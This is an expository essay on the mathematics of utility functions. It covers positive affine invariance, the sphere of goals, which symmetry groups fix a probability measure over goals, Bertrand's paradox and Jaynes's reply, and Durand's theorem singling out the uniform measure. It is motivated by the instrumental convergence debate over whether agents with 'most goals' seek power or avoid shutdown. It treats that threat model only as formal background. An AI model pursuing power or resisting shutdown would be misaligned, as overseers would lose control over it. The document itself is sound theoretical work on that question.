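# Affine Invariance of Utility Functions and Probability Measures over Goals

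## When do two utility functions express the same goal?

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number that is higher the more the agent wants it. Claims about "most possible goals", rather than a particular utility function, are common in the debate over instrumental convergence, the idea that a few things, such as power or staying in existence, are useful for almost any end. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes the claim that agents with "most possible final goals" tend to seek power and restates it as a claim about an agent with a randomly generated utility function. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* grants, for the sake of argument, that a carelessly designed artificial agent has desires "sampled randomly from the space of all possible desires".

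In a finite collection, "most" means more than half of the members. Counting doesn't work for possible goals, because there are infinitely many even in very small cases. Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes, and the only open question is how good the middle one is on a scale from 0 (as bad as the worst) to 1 (as good as the best). There are as many positions below 0.1 as above it, because the rule x → 0.1 + 9x pairs every position below 0.1 with one above it. The claim that most such agents put the middle outcome above 0.1 therefore requires a way to weight the two ranges. A probability measure provides the weights by assigning a probability to each set of goals. "Most goals have property X" can then mean that the goals with property X have a total probability above one half, or close to 1 if the speaker intends something stronger.

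Assigning probabilities to goals requires first defining what counts as one goal. Utility functions are the wrong objects to assign probabilities to directly, because many different utility functions lead to exactly the same choices.

### Lotteries and the uniqueness theorem

Suppose there are n mutually exclusive outcomes, where n is finite. A lottery is a probability distribution over these outcomes, such as a 30% chance of the first and a 70% chance of the third. If a utility function u assigns the outcomes the numbers u₁, ..., uₙ, the expected utility of a lottery with probabilities p₁, ..., pₙ is p₁u₁ + ... + pₙuₙ. An expected utility maximizer picks a lottery with the highest expected utility.

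John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when an agent's preferences take this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists their axioms of 1944 as four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one no worse than the other.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
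- Continuity: in such a chain, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

If an agent meets all four, there is a utility function u such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. By the same theorem, u is "unique up to positive affine transformation", meaning that every function au + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences, and no other function does. The encyclopedia compares this to temperature, where multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 turns Celsius into Fahrenheit without changing which of two days is warmer.

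To prove uniqueness, let W be an outcome the agent likes least and B one she likes most, and suppose she is not indifferent between them. For each outcome x, there is exactly one probability p at which she is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that yields B with probability p and W otherwise. Since p depends only on her preferences, any utility function that represents them must satisfy u(x) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(W). We can choose any number for u(W) and any larger number for u(B), and these two values determine the rest of the function. If v is the version with v(W) = 0 and v(B) = 1, then every other version has the form a·v + b, where b is the new value of W and a is the new distance from W to B.

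An example in Arbital's online explainer *Utility function* has three outcomes: no ice cream (utility 0), vanilla (5) and chocolate (8). Lottery A is an even chance of no ice cream or chocolate, B is vanilla for certain, and C is a 30% chance of no ice cream and a 70% chance of chocolate. The table gives their expected utilities under the original function, under a positive affine transformation of it, and under its square, which is not a positive affine transformation.

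| Lottery | u = (0, 5, 8) | 2u + 5 = (5, 15, 21) | u² = (0, 25, 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| C | 5.6 | 16.2 | 44.8 |

The first two columns both put C above B and B above A. For any positive a, au + b ranks all lotteries in the same order as u, because probabilities add up to 1 and the new expected utility is therefore a times the old one, plus b. Squaring the utilities keeps the order of the three outcomes but moves A above B, so a goal in this sense contains more than a ranking of outcomes. It also contains the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which stay the same for every b and every positive a. Here, the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla, so the agent would swap vanilla for a gamble on chocolate or nothing once the chance of chocolate exceeded 5/8.

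The constant b must be added to the utility of every outcome, including those that are easy to forget. A forum post, *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, sets vanilla at 3, chocolate at 8 and getting neither at 0. An even chance of chocolate or neither is then worth 4, so it beats certain vanilla. Adding 4 to all three utilities preserves this preference, because the gamble is now worth 8 and vanilla 7. If the utility of getting neither is mistakenly left at 0, the gamble comes to only 6 and the preference appears to reverse.

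A goal is a class of utility functions that differ only by positive affine transformations. Anyone who cared only about the order of outcomes would use a coarser equivalence and merge many of these goals into one. The definition assumes that agents maximize expected utility. Tarsney calls this assumption substantive, but says it concerns what instrumental rationality is, because it is compatible with any ranking of the final outcomes.

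### The sphere of goals

A utility function over n outcomes is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. In *Geometry on the Utility Space*, Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues (2015) worked out the shape of the space that results from merging all points that express the same goal into one. They study voting, so their outcomes are candidates. With three candidates, each goal occupies a half-plane whose edge is the line of constant functions, where all three utilities are equal. Changing b moves a point parallel to that line, and changing a moves it towards the line or away from it.

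Two steps reduce each half-plane to a single point. The first is to subtract the mean utility from each utility. For the ice cream function (0, 5, 8), the mean is 13/3, which leaves (−13/3, 2/3, 11/3). Adding a constant b to every utility also changes the mean by b, so the subtraction cancels it. The resulting numbers always sum to zero, which reduces the dimension from n to n − 1.

The second step is to divide the list by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the length is about 5.72 and the result is about (−0.758, 0.117, 0.642). Multiplying the function by a positive a also multiplies the length by a, so the division cancels a. The function 2u + 5 = (5, 15, 21) has twice the length after the first step and ends at the same point. The two steps remove no other information, because if two functions end at the same point, undoing the steps gives one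 as a positive affine transformation of the other. The points at distance 1 from the centre of an (n − 1)-dimensional space form a sphere of dimension n − 2, and each point represents one goal.

A rule like this, which picks one utility function to represent each goal, is called a normalization. Durand and colleagues set the length to 1. Many authors set the variance to 1 instead, which only multiplies every point by √n, giving a bigger sphere with the same directions. Range normalization sets the lowest utility to 0 and the highest to 1, and turns the ice cream function into (0, 0.625, 1). Durand and colleagues warn that their normalized utilities cannot be compared between agents. If one agent's normalized utility for an outcome is −0.71 and another's is −0.79, the second does not necessarily dislike it more.

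Comparing lotteries shows why a goal is a direction, without normalizing anything. Moving from one lottery to another raises some probabilities and lowers others, and the changes sum to zero. The move is an improvement if the changes, each multiplied by the utility of its outcome, add up to a positive number. Adding b to every utility leaves that total the same because the changes sum to zero, and multiplying every utility by a positive a doesn't change the total's sign. With three outcomes, the lotteries can be drawn as a triangle with a pure outcome at each corner. An agent's indifference lines are parallel lines across the triangle, and her goal is the direction perpendicular to them in which lotteries get better.

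With two outcomes the sphere has dimension 0 and consists of two points, one for preferring each outcome. The strength of the preference cannot be measured without a third outcome for comparison. With three outcomes the goals form a circle. The six strict orders of the outcomes divide it into six equal arcs, and two outcomes tie only at the six points where arcs meet. A goal's position within an arc depends on how close the middle outcome is in utility to the best or the worst. With four outcomes the goals form the surface of an ordinary ball, which the 24 strict orders divide into triangles. Goals on the sides of the triangles have a tie, and goals at the corners have only two distinct utilities, as when an agent wants one outcome and is indifferent among the other three.

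### Why total indifference has to go

A constant utility function, which represents an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes, has no corresponding point on the sphere. Subtracting its mean leaves a vector of zeros, which can't be scaled to unit length because that would require dividing by zero.

Keeping total indifference as one more point among the goals would also make it impossible to define a distance between them. Multiplying a utility function u by 0.001 leaves the goal unchanged but makes its utilities almost equal, and smaller factors bring them arbitrarily close to a constant function. Every goal is thus arbitrarily close to total indifference, and Durand and colleagues conclude that no distance is compatible with the space while total indifference remains in it. *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (2020) similarly describes total indifference as "the glue that binds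 the whole space together into essentially a single point".

Tarsney argues, without relying on geometry, that a prediction about agents can give constant utility functions probability zero, because a system with such a function has in effect no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. Anyone who wants to include indifference can treat it as a separate point. *Intersecting families of sets and the topology of cones in economics* does this for linear preferences, whose space becomes a sphere plus that point. Durand and colleagues suggest drawing indifference with some fixed probability and otherwise drawing from the sphere.

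### Measures, permutations, rotations and reversal

A probability measure on the sphere, or measure for short, gives each region a probability between 0 and 1. The whole sphere has probability 1, and the probabilities of regions that do not overlap add up. With two outcomes, a measure is a single number, the probability that the agent prefers the first. With three, the sphere is a circle, and one possible measure gives each arc a probability proportional to its length, as a fair spinner would. Each strict order then has probability 1/6, and any single goal has probability 0. Another measure gives each of three points probability 1/3 and the rest of the circle probability 0. Both measures are valid, and neither is part of the sphere's definition. A random goal is a goal drawn from a stated measure, so the phrase has no meaning until someone states one.

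Three ways of moving goals around the sphere matter when comparing measures. One is permutation, which rearranges the same utilities among the outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives an example with eight states of a small virtual environment, the first of which is permanent shutdown. An agent with the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1) does best to shut down. If we swap the first and last values to get (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), the agent does best to enter the room that contains the last state. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose theorems Thorstad examines, made "most" precise by counting such rearrangements, which is possible because any one list has only finitely many of them.

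A measure is symmetric if no permutation of the outcomes changes it. In Tarsney's terms, any assignment of utilities to outcomes is then as likely as any other assignment of the same utilities. A permutation also preserves the list of a goal's normalized utilities, changing only which outcome has which. This list, without the outcomes, can be called the goal's utility profile.

A rotation turns the whole sphere rigidly about its centre, so the angle between any two goals stays the same. Unlike a permutation, it can change the profile. On the circle for three outcomes, a 30-degree turn takes the direction of (2, −1, −1) to that of (1, 0, −1). An agent with the first goal has one favourite and is indifferent between the other two outcomes, while an agent with the second has evenly spaced utilities for the three. Some permutations of three outcomes are also rotations. For example, moving each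 utility to the next outcome in a cycle turns the circle by 120 degrees. Swapping just two outcomes reflects the circle, which the strict definition of a rotation excludes.

Reversal replaces u with −u, which moves each goal to the opposite point of the sphere. It reverses every preference but keeps the relative sizes of the differences in utility. After reversal, the ice cream agent prefers no ice cream to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate. An agent and her opposite agree about two lotteries only when both are indifferent between them.

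### Goals and their opposites

If a could be negative as well as positive, u and −u would fall into the same class, and the space of classes would be real projective space instead of a sphere. In real projective space, each pair of opposite points on the sphere counts as one point. Mardia (2024), in *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*, describes the sphere as the space of directions and projective space as the space of axes, or unsigned directions, which is in some sense half of a sphere. *On the power of axial tests of uniformity on spheres* (2019) mentions an example of axial data, the optical axes of quartz crystals, which have no front or back end.

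A nonconstant utility function and its negative express opposite goals, but projective space represents both by the same point. With two outcomes, for example, projective space is a single point, so an agent who wants the first outcome is indistinguishable from one who wants to avoid it. The sphere is the right space for goals because it represents opposite goals by different points.

Projective space can still describe measures that are unchanged by reversal. *A new method to simulate the Bingham and related distributions* (2013) notes that a density that takes the same value at x and −x is also a density on projective space. Splitting the probability of each set of axes equally between its two ends recovers the original measure. For any other measure, this split gives the wrong answer. With three or more outcomes, a measure can be symmetric under permutations and still change under reversal.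 Suppose one measure gives probability 1/3 to each of the three goals with a single favourite, such as (2, −1, −1), and another gives probability 1/3 to each of their opposites, such as (−2, 1, 1). Both are symmetric under permutations, and they become the same measure on projective space. Yet every agent wants one outcome under the first measure and wants to avoid one outcome under the second, while being indifferent between the other two outcomes in both cases.

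## Does this equivalence fix a probability measure over goals?

The equivalence does not fix a probability measure over goals. It groups each utility function u with every function au + b, where a > 0, and counts each group as one goal. Any assignment of probabilities to these goals is compatible with that grouping.

To prove this, we can pick any probability measure on the sphere and draw a goal from it. We then take the normalized utility function that represents the goal, choose a positive number a and a number b by any random method, multiply every utility by a, and add b. The resulting utility function still expresses the goal we drew, so the goals of utility functions generated this way follow the measure we picked.

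Someone could give probability 99% to the ice cream goal, (0, 5, 8), and 1% to its opposite. This may be a poor model of random goals, but it doesn't conflict with affine invariance.

Requiring that positive affine transformations leave the distribution over utility functions unchanged does not help either, because no probability distribution meets this requirement. Adding 1 to every utility moves the functions with a mean between 0 and 1 to those with a mean between 1 and 2, and likewise for every other pair of neighbouring integers. All these sets would therefore need the same probability. Since there are infinitely many of them, each probability would have to be 0, but the sets together contain every utility function, so their probabilities must total 1. If we allow weights with an infinite total, the requirement has many solutions and does not select one. For example, giving a and b the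 joint density 1/a² satisfies it whatever measure on the sphere we combine this density with.

This equivalence does not fix a probability measure over goals. A positive affine transformation moves a utility function only within its own class, so every point on the sphere stays where it is. Invariance under a transformation constrains a measure only if the transformation maps some goals to different goals, because a set of goals and its image must then have the same probability.

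### Which symmetries would fix one?

We could therefore ask for a measure that is unchanged by some further group of transformations, meaning a set that contains every combination of its members and the inverse of each. The table shows how many measures on the sphere each group leaves unchanged when there are at least three outcomes.

| Group | Measures that survive |
|---|---|
| Positive affine transformations | All |
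| Permutations of the outcomes | Infinitely many |
| Permutations and reversal | Infinitely many |
| Rotations | One, the uniform measure on the sphere |
| All invertible linear maps | None |

The middle rows follow from a general result about orbits. The orbit of a goal is the set of all goals that the group can turn it into. Koning (2023) explains in *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* that each orbit of a compact group carries exactly one invariant probability measure, and that every invariant measure on the whole space is a mixture of these. "Compact" means, roughly, that the transformations do not extend to infinity, so it makes sense to draw one uniformly. Finite groups and the group of rotations are compact.

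Under permutations, the orbit of a goal consists of the goals with the same utility profile, and there are at most n! of them. To draw from a symmetric measure, we can draw a profile and then assign its utilities to the outcomes in random order. Symmetry requires the random order but doesn't restrict how we choose the profile. With three outcomes, the profile is a single number m, the utility of the middle outcome when the worst has 0 and the best has 1. Every probability distribution for m gives a symmetric measure. Reversal replaces m with 1 − m, so adding it to the group only requires the distribution of m to be symmetric about 1/2.

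Permutation invariance does determine the probabilities of rankings if ties have probability 0, because each of the n! strict orders must then have probability 1/n!. Voting theorists call this model the Impartial Culture when each voter draws an order independently from this distribution. Durand and colleagues wanted to extend the model from orders to utilities, and noted that infinitely many distributions over utilities treat the candidates alike and reproduce it.

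Rotations leave no such freedom, because they can carry any goal on the sphere to any other. With three outcomes, the goals form a circle. If we cut it into k equal arcs, a rotation carries each arc to the next, so invariance requires each to have probability 1/k. Since this holds for every k, the probability of any arc must be proportional to its length.

In higher dimensions, we can average over rotations instead. *A Class of Homeomorphisms on Homogeneous Spaces of a Group Action* (2023) gives a version of this proof, which goes back to André Weil. For any continuous function f on the sphere, we apply a uniformly random rotation to a starting goal and average the value of f at the rotated goal. The average is the same for every starting goal, because changing the starting goal only reshuffles the rotations we average over. These averages define an invariant measure. Any other invariant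 measure must give f the same average, since rotating its goals at random doesn't change the average of f. The invariant measure is therefore unique.

The uniqueness depends on the strong assumption of rotation invariance. A rotation can turn an agent with a single favourite outcome into one with evenly spaced utilities, and the definition of a goal does not make these two agents interchangeable.

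The definition doesn't mention lengths or angles either, so one might ask for a measure that every invertible linear map preserves, even one that distorts lengths and angles. Such maps turn goals into goals, because they send positive multiples of a list to positive multiples of its image. With three outcomes, we can write each goal as x(2, −1, −1) + y(0, 1, −1), and one such map doubles x and halves y. It turns (1, 0, −1) into (2, −0.75, −1.25), which lowers m from 0.5 to about 0.15. Applying the map again lowers m to about 0.04.

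Each application divides the ratio y/x by 4. The goals with positive x and y and a ratio between 1/4 and 1 therefore move to those with a ratio between 1/16 and 1/4, then between 1/64 and 1/16, and so on. As with the shifts of the mean, infinitely many separate sets would need the same probability, so each has probability 0. The same argument applies to the other goals off the two axes, so an invariant measure would have to put all its probability on four goals: (2, −1, −1), (0, 1, −1) and their opposites. A map that stretches along different axes would force all the probability onto four different goals, so no probability measure is invariant under both maps. Monod (2023), in *Some comments on piecewise-projective groups of the line*, gives essentially this argument for projective space, where opposite goals coincide. It extends to more outcomes if the map stretches each axis by a different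 factor. With only two outcomes, there is no ratio to change, and a measure that gives each goal probability 1/2 is invariant.

### Bertrand's paradox and Jaynes's reply

The traditional rule for assigning probabilities without evidence is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives we have no reason to distinguish. In the late 1880s, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that the principle fails when there are infinitely many alternatives. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, translates Bertrand's complaint that an instruction to choose at random among them "is not a sufficient indication" of what to do.

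Bertrand's best-known example is a chord drawn at random in a circle. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? There are at least three ways to apply the principle:

- Fix one end of the chord and spread its direction evenly over 180 degrees. The chord is longer than the side for 60 of them, so the answer is 1/3.
- Spread the chord's distance from the centre evenly between 0 and the radius. The chord is longer if this distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
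- Spread the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the problem had a single answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) advised against guessing which chords are equally likely. He instead noted that the question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on either.

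Jaynes pictured tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. If changing the circle's size makes no difference, the density of the chords' midpoints per unit of area must be proportional to r^(q − 2), where r is the distance from the centre and q is some positive number. This rules out the answer 1/3 but allows both 1/2 (q = 1) and 1/4 (q = 2). If shifting the circle also makes no difference, q must be 1 and the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

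A group determines exactly one invariant probability measure if it is compact and can map any possibility to any other. Jaynes's example of a shuffled pack of cards meets both conditions, since the 52! permutations can turn any order into any other. Rotations of the sphere of goals also meet both. Permutations of the outcomes form a compact group, but they can't map every goal to every other because they never change the utility profile. Invertible linear maps can, but their group is not compact. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Shifts and changes of size don't form a compact group either, yet Jaynes gets a probability from them because he counts only the straws that hit the circle.

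If we hear only that an agent has a random goal over three outcomes, we don't know how the outcomes are labelled, or which zero and unit the utilities use. By Jaynes's reasoning, the measure should not depend on these details, so it should be invariant under permutations and positive affine transformations. Infinitely many measures satisfy this condition. A rotation is different, because it usually changes what the agent wants and not just how we describe it. If we also required the measure not to depend on lengths or angles between goals, which we haven't been told either, it would have to be invariant under all linear maps, and no measure is. Jaynes suspected something similar in a puzzle about mixing water and wine, where so much is unspecified that "the invariance group is too large". To justify invariance under rotations, we need a reason to adopt one particular notion of length.

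Even for chords, Jaynes's symmetries don't fix the answer on their own. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derived all three of Bertrand's answers from the same requirements about rotation, size and position. Suppose we throw darts instead of straws, and each dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If we shift the circle, a tossed straw stays put and its chord gets a new midpoint, whereas a dart stays put and defines a new chord. Indifference to position then requires the darts to be spread evenly over the area, and the answer is 1/4. If we instead spin a needle to choose a point on the circle, and spin it again to choose a direction from there, the answer is 1/3. Drory concludes that Jaynes's analysis describes tossing straws but doesn't show that this is the right way to pick a chord.

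Shackel also rejects Jaynes's solution, arguing that it replaces Bertrand's question with a narrower one. In his view, we need a measure of size before we can apply indifference to a continuum, because we have to give sets of equal size equal probability. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Are quantum measurements universal?*, agrees that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing", but argues that, given one, averaging over all the ways of choosing at random gives a unique answer. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) uses this result to respond to Shackel.

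*The Principles of Probability* (2025) treats the principle more modestly, as a tool that narrows down the possible distributions but may leave more than one. On this account, indifference about chords requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference, which allows any answer from 0 to 1 to Bertrand's question. Requiring invariance under permutations and reversal likewise leaves many possible distributions over goals. With three outcomes, the chance that m exceeds 0.9 can be anything from 0, if m is always 1/2, to 50%, if m is always 0 or 1 with equal probability. Without the reversal requirement, it can be anything up to 100%.

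### Three outcomes on a hexagon and a circle

Choosing a normalization raises a problem much like Bertrand's. With three outcomes, the range-normalized utilities are 0, m and 1 in some order, and the resulting points form six edges of a cube. Viewed along the cube's diagonal from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), these edges form a regular hexagon. Each side contains the goals with one strict order of the outcomes, and m is the position along the side. If we spread probability evenly along the hexagon, m is uniform between 0 and 1.

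Variance normalization puts the same goals on a circle, where each side of the hexagon becomes an arc of 60 degrees. Let θ be the angle from the middle of the arc, so that θ runs from −30 to 30 degrees as m runs from 0 to 1. The two are related by tan θ = (2m − 1)/√3. Spreading probability evenly along the circle makes θ uniform, and a change of variables gives m the density

6√3 / (π(3 + (2m − 1)²)).

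The density on the circle is about 1.10 at m = 1/2 and 0.83 at the ends, compared with 1 everywhere for the hexagon. The middle of a side is closer to the centre than the corners are, so a stretch of the same length covers a wider angle there and gets more probability on the circle.

An agent with m above 0.9 would rather have the middle outcome for certain than a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst. The probability of such a goal is 10% on the hexagon and 8.7% on the circle, where m exceeds 0.9 when θ is above about 24.8 degrees, which leaves 5.2 of the 60 degrees. Both measures are unchanged by permutations and reversal, so these symmetries give no reason to choose one number over the other.

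Other normalizations give different numbers. For example, we could scale each utility function so that the best outcome is exactly 1 above the mean, or so that the worst is exactly 1 below it. Under either rule, the goals form a triangle.

| What the normalization sets to 1 | Shape | Chance that m exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | Hexagon | 10% |
| Variance | Circle | 8.7% |
| Best minus mean | Triangle | 18.2% |
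| Mean minus worst | Triangle pointing the other way | 5.3% |

All four rules represent the same goals, and all four measures are symmetric under permutations. The triangles are not symmetric under reversal, which swaps one for the other.

A simulation of random agents can involve the same choice even if its designer never normalizes anything. If we draw three utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the middle one is equally likely to be anywhere between the other two, so m is uniform, as on the hexagon. If we draw them independently from a standard normal distribution, every direction is equally likely, so the goals are spread evenly around the circle.

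Jaynes's method alone can't determine whether to prefer the circle or the hexagon, because the hexagon has a suitable group of its own. Sliding every goal the same distance around the perimeter is much like a rotation. These slides form a compact group and can carry any goal to any other, and the only probability measure they leave unchanged is the one spread evenly around the hexagon. To prefer the circle, we need an argument for measuring distances between goals by angle. A theorem by Durand and colleagues supports this, but it requires at least four outcomes.

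## What singles out the uniform measure on the sphere?

Before we can spread probability evenly over goals, we need to know how far apart two goals are. With at least four outcomes, Durand and colleagues prove that two conditions leave only one way to measure this, apart from the choice of unit. Their theorem covers Riemannian metrics. A metric of this kind measures small steps with an inner product, a rule for lengths and angles like the ordinary dot product, and the distance between two goals is the length of the shortest path between them. The conditions are:

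- Unless two goals are opposites, the goals that preserve every preference they share form a shortest path between them.
- Permuting the outcomes in the same way for both goals doesn't change the distance between them.

Only the round metric and its multiples meet both conditions. The round distance between two goals is the angle between their points on the unit sphere, which is the arccosine of the points' dot product.

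The first condition comes with a story in which Betty gradually talks Alice into adopting her goal. Unless Betty argues in a roundabout way, Alice should take a shortest path, and she should never give up a preference that she and Betty shared from the start. Durand (2015), in *Towards Less Manipulable Voting Systems*, gives an example with four outcomes, in which Alice has utilities (−10, 0, 1, 2) and Betty has (10, 0, 1, 2). Their goals are 161 degrees apart, out of a possible 180, but they agree about any two lotteries that give the first outcome the same probability. On the direct path, Alice's utility for the first outcome rises from −10 to 10 and her other utilities stay the same. If she went through (0, 2, 1, 0) instead, she would temporarily prefer the second outcome to the fourth, although she and Betty both started with the opposite preference. Durand accepts that people may change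 their minds like this, but doesn't consider it a shortest path.

The goals that preserve everything u and v agree on are exactly the weighted sums αu + βv, where α and β are nonnegative and not both zero. If both agents welcome a move from one lottery to another, so does an agent whose utility is a weighted sum of theirs. If w is not such a sum, even after a positive affine transformation, some plane through the centre separates w from all the weighted sums, so there is a move that both agents welcome and an agent with utility w rejects. On the sphere, the weighted sums form an arc of a great circle, a circle whose centre is the centre of the sphere. The first condition therefore makes great circles the straight lines of the space of goals.

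### Why only one metric is left

If we project a globe from its centre onto a flat sheet, great circles become straight lines. In 1865, Eugenio Beltrami found that the only surfaces with a flat map that shows shortest paths as straight lines are those of constant curvature, which bend by the same amount everywhere (Papadopoulos, 2013, *On Hilbert's fourth problem*). The result also holds in higher dimensions. By the first condition, the space of goals has such a map, so its curvature is constant. The curvature must also be positive because the space is a closed sphere, so its geometry is that of an ordinary round sphere of some size.

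This doesn't yet determine the distance between two particular goals, because there are many ways to match the points of a round sphere with goals. The match must turn great circles into great circles, so by a classical theorem of projective geometry it comes from a linear map. The distance between two goals is therefore the angle between them according to some inner product on the lists that sum to zero. Every inner product satisfies the first condition, including those that give some outcomes more weight than others.

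The second condition narrows these down to one. Let vⱼ be the zero-sum list of an agent who wants only outcome j, such as (3/4, −1/4, −1/4, −1/4) for the first of four outcomes. Since permutations preserve distances, all these lists have the same squared length s, and any two of them have the same inner product t. The n lists add up to zero, so the inner product of v₁ with their sum is zero, which gives s + (n − 1)t = 0, or t = −s/(n − 1). Every zero-sum list is a combination of the vⱼ, so s determines the whole inner product, and changing s only changes the unit of length. With four outcomes, the angle between two agents with different single favourites has cosine −1/3, so it is about 109 degrees.

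With three outcomes, the first condition rules out very little. The goals form a circle, and the direct route between two of them is the arc that joins them, however we measure its length. Durand and colleagues point out that distance along the hexagon of range-normalized goals meets both conditions. Many other distances do too, since we can define the length of an arc as its probability under any measure on the circle that has a positive, continuous density and is unchanged by permutations and reversal. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the circle's 8.7% to the hexagon's 10% for the chance that m exceeds 0.9.

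The counterpart of the hexagon for four outcomes does violate the first condition. The range-normalized goals now form twelve flat squares, one for each choice of best and worst outcome, which meet along their edges. Suppose Alice has utilities (1, 0.5, 0, 0.77) and Betty has (0.5, 1, 0, 0.77). An even chance of the first or second outcome is worth 0.75 to each of them, so both would rather have the fourth outcome for certain. The shortest path along the squares from Alice's utilities to Betty's goes through (1, 1, 0, 0.77), where the gamble is worth 1 and is better than the fourth outcome. The arc on the sphere goes through (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0.77), where the fourth outcome is still better.

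### From distances to probabilities

A Riemannian metric also determines areas, or volumes in higher dimensions. The sphere's total area is finite, so dividing each region's area by the total gives a probability measure. For the round metric, this is the uniform measure. Durand and colleagues add that it is the only measure that gives the same probability to all balls of the same radius, where a ball contains every goal within a certain angle of its centre.

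To draw a goal from this measure, we draw n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, subtract their mean from each, and scale the resulting list to length 1. For example, the draws (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.5) give the goal (0.13, −0.84, 0.45, 0.26). This works because the joint density of independent standard normals depends only on the sum of their squares, so rotations leave it unchanged.

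The uniform measure can also serve as a baseline for other measures. Any single goal usually has probability 0, so calling one goal more probable than another only makes sense if we compare neighbourhoods of equal size. We can therefore describe another measure by its density relative to the uniform measure. Durand and colleagues suggest the von Mises–Fisher family for populations whose goals cluster around a central goal, called the pole. Its density is proportional to exp(κ cos θ), where θ is the angle from the pole and κ ≥ 0 sets the concentration. If κ is 0, the measure is uniform. With four outcomes and κ = 10, about 74% of goals are within 30 degrees of the pole, compared with 6.7% under the uniform measure.

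The pole of a von Mises–Fisher measure can be anywhere on the sphere, so it can express more than a ranking of outcomes. For instance, it can be close to the border where the third and fourth outcomes swap places but far from the border where the first and second do. But no goal is unchanged by every permutation of the outcomes, so the measure always favours some outcomes over others when κ is above 0.

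### Independent normal utilities

Another argument for the uniform measure starts with the utilities. *A Note on Data Simulations for Voting by Evaluation* (2021) extends the Impartial Culture to numerical evaluations by drawing each voter's evaluations of the candidates independently from the same distribution. The resulting measure over goals is symmetric, but it depends on which distribution we choose. For example, normal and uniform distributions lead to different measures.

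Rotational symmetry would single out the uniform measure. John Herschel (1850) and James Clerk Maxwell (1860) argued that if the components of a random vector are independent and rotations don't change its distribution, then each component is normal with mean 0 and the same variance. The proof is short if the components have a continuous density f. The joint density of two of them is f(x)f(y), and by rotational symmetry it depends only on x² + y². If we write f(x)/f(0) as g(x²), then g(a)g(b) = g(a + b) for all nonnegative a and b. The only continuous solutions are exponentials, so f(x) is proportional to exp(−cx²). The constant c must be positive, since otherwise the total probability would be infinite.

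Maxwell applied this to the velocities of gas molecules. The axes are arbitrary because a gas at rest has no preferred direction, so the east–west component of velocity should have the same distribution as the component along a line 30 degrees away. But with utilities, each axis stands for an outcome. A rotated axis stands for a blend, such as 0.87 times the utility of the first outcome plus 0.5 times that of the second, and there is no obvious reason why a blend should be distributed like a single utility. For example, if two utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, their sum has a triangular distribution.

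The theorem also assumes more than the uniform measure on the sphere requires. It assumes symmetry under all rotations of the full list of n utilities, including those that change the mean, even though the mean has no meaning for a goal. If we multiply each list of independent normals by a random positive number, the goals stay uniform on the sphere, but the utilities are in general neither independent nor normal. Normal draws are therefore a convenient way to produce the measure, but adopting it does not require believing that utilities are normally distributed.

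### Maximum entropy

The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out density compatible with what we know. The spread of a density f is its entropy, the integral of −f ln f. If we know only that each utility has mean 0 and variance 1, the utilities are independent and normal under the density with the highest entropy, so the goals are uniform on the sphere.

Suppose we know instead that each utility lies between 0 and 1. The maximum-entropy density then makes the utilities independent and uniform on that interval. After range normalization, the n − 2 utilities between the lowest and the highest are still independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Maximizing entropy therefore also supports the rival measure, which is uniform after range normalization.

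Preferences don't determine which constraint to use, because rescaling a utility function changes its variance and range but not the goal it represents. Fixing either the variance or the range normalizes the utility function, and the principle turns that normalization into a measure.

Applying the maximum entropy principle directly to goals doesn't single out the uniform measure on the sphere, because the entropy of a density depends on how we measure area. The uniform measure on the sphere has the highest entropy if we use area on the round sphere. With four outcomes, range normalization instead puts goals on twelve flat squares, and if we use the area of those squares, the uniform measure on them has the highest entropy. Durand and colleagues call the von Mises–Fisher distribution the "natural" choice when we know only the mean vector, because it has the highest entropy for that mean. This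 also assumes that we use area on the round sphere.

### Does the distance have to be Riemannian?

The theorem is the better argument, since neither of its conditions involves variance or rotations, but it compares only Riemannian metrics. Durand and colleagues defend this restriction by calling it "a natural desire" to put a metric of this kind on a smooth space. The restriction matters a great deal. Papadopoulos quotes the geometer Herbert Busemann, who described Beltrami's result as "a Riemannian theorem without a simple analogue in more general spaces". The important assumption is that small distances come from an inner product. Smoothness isn't needed, because the result holds even for Riemannian metrics that are merely continuous.

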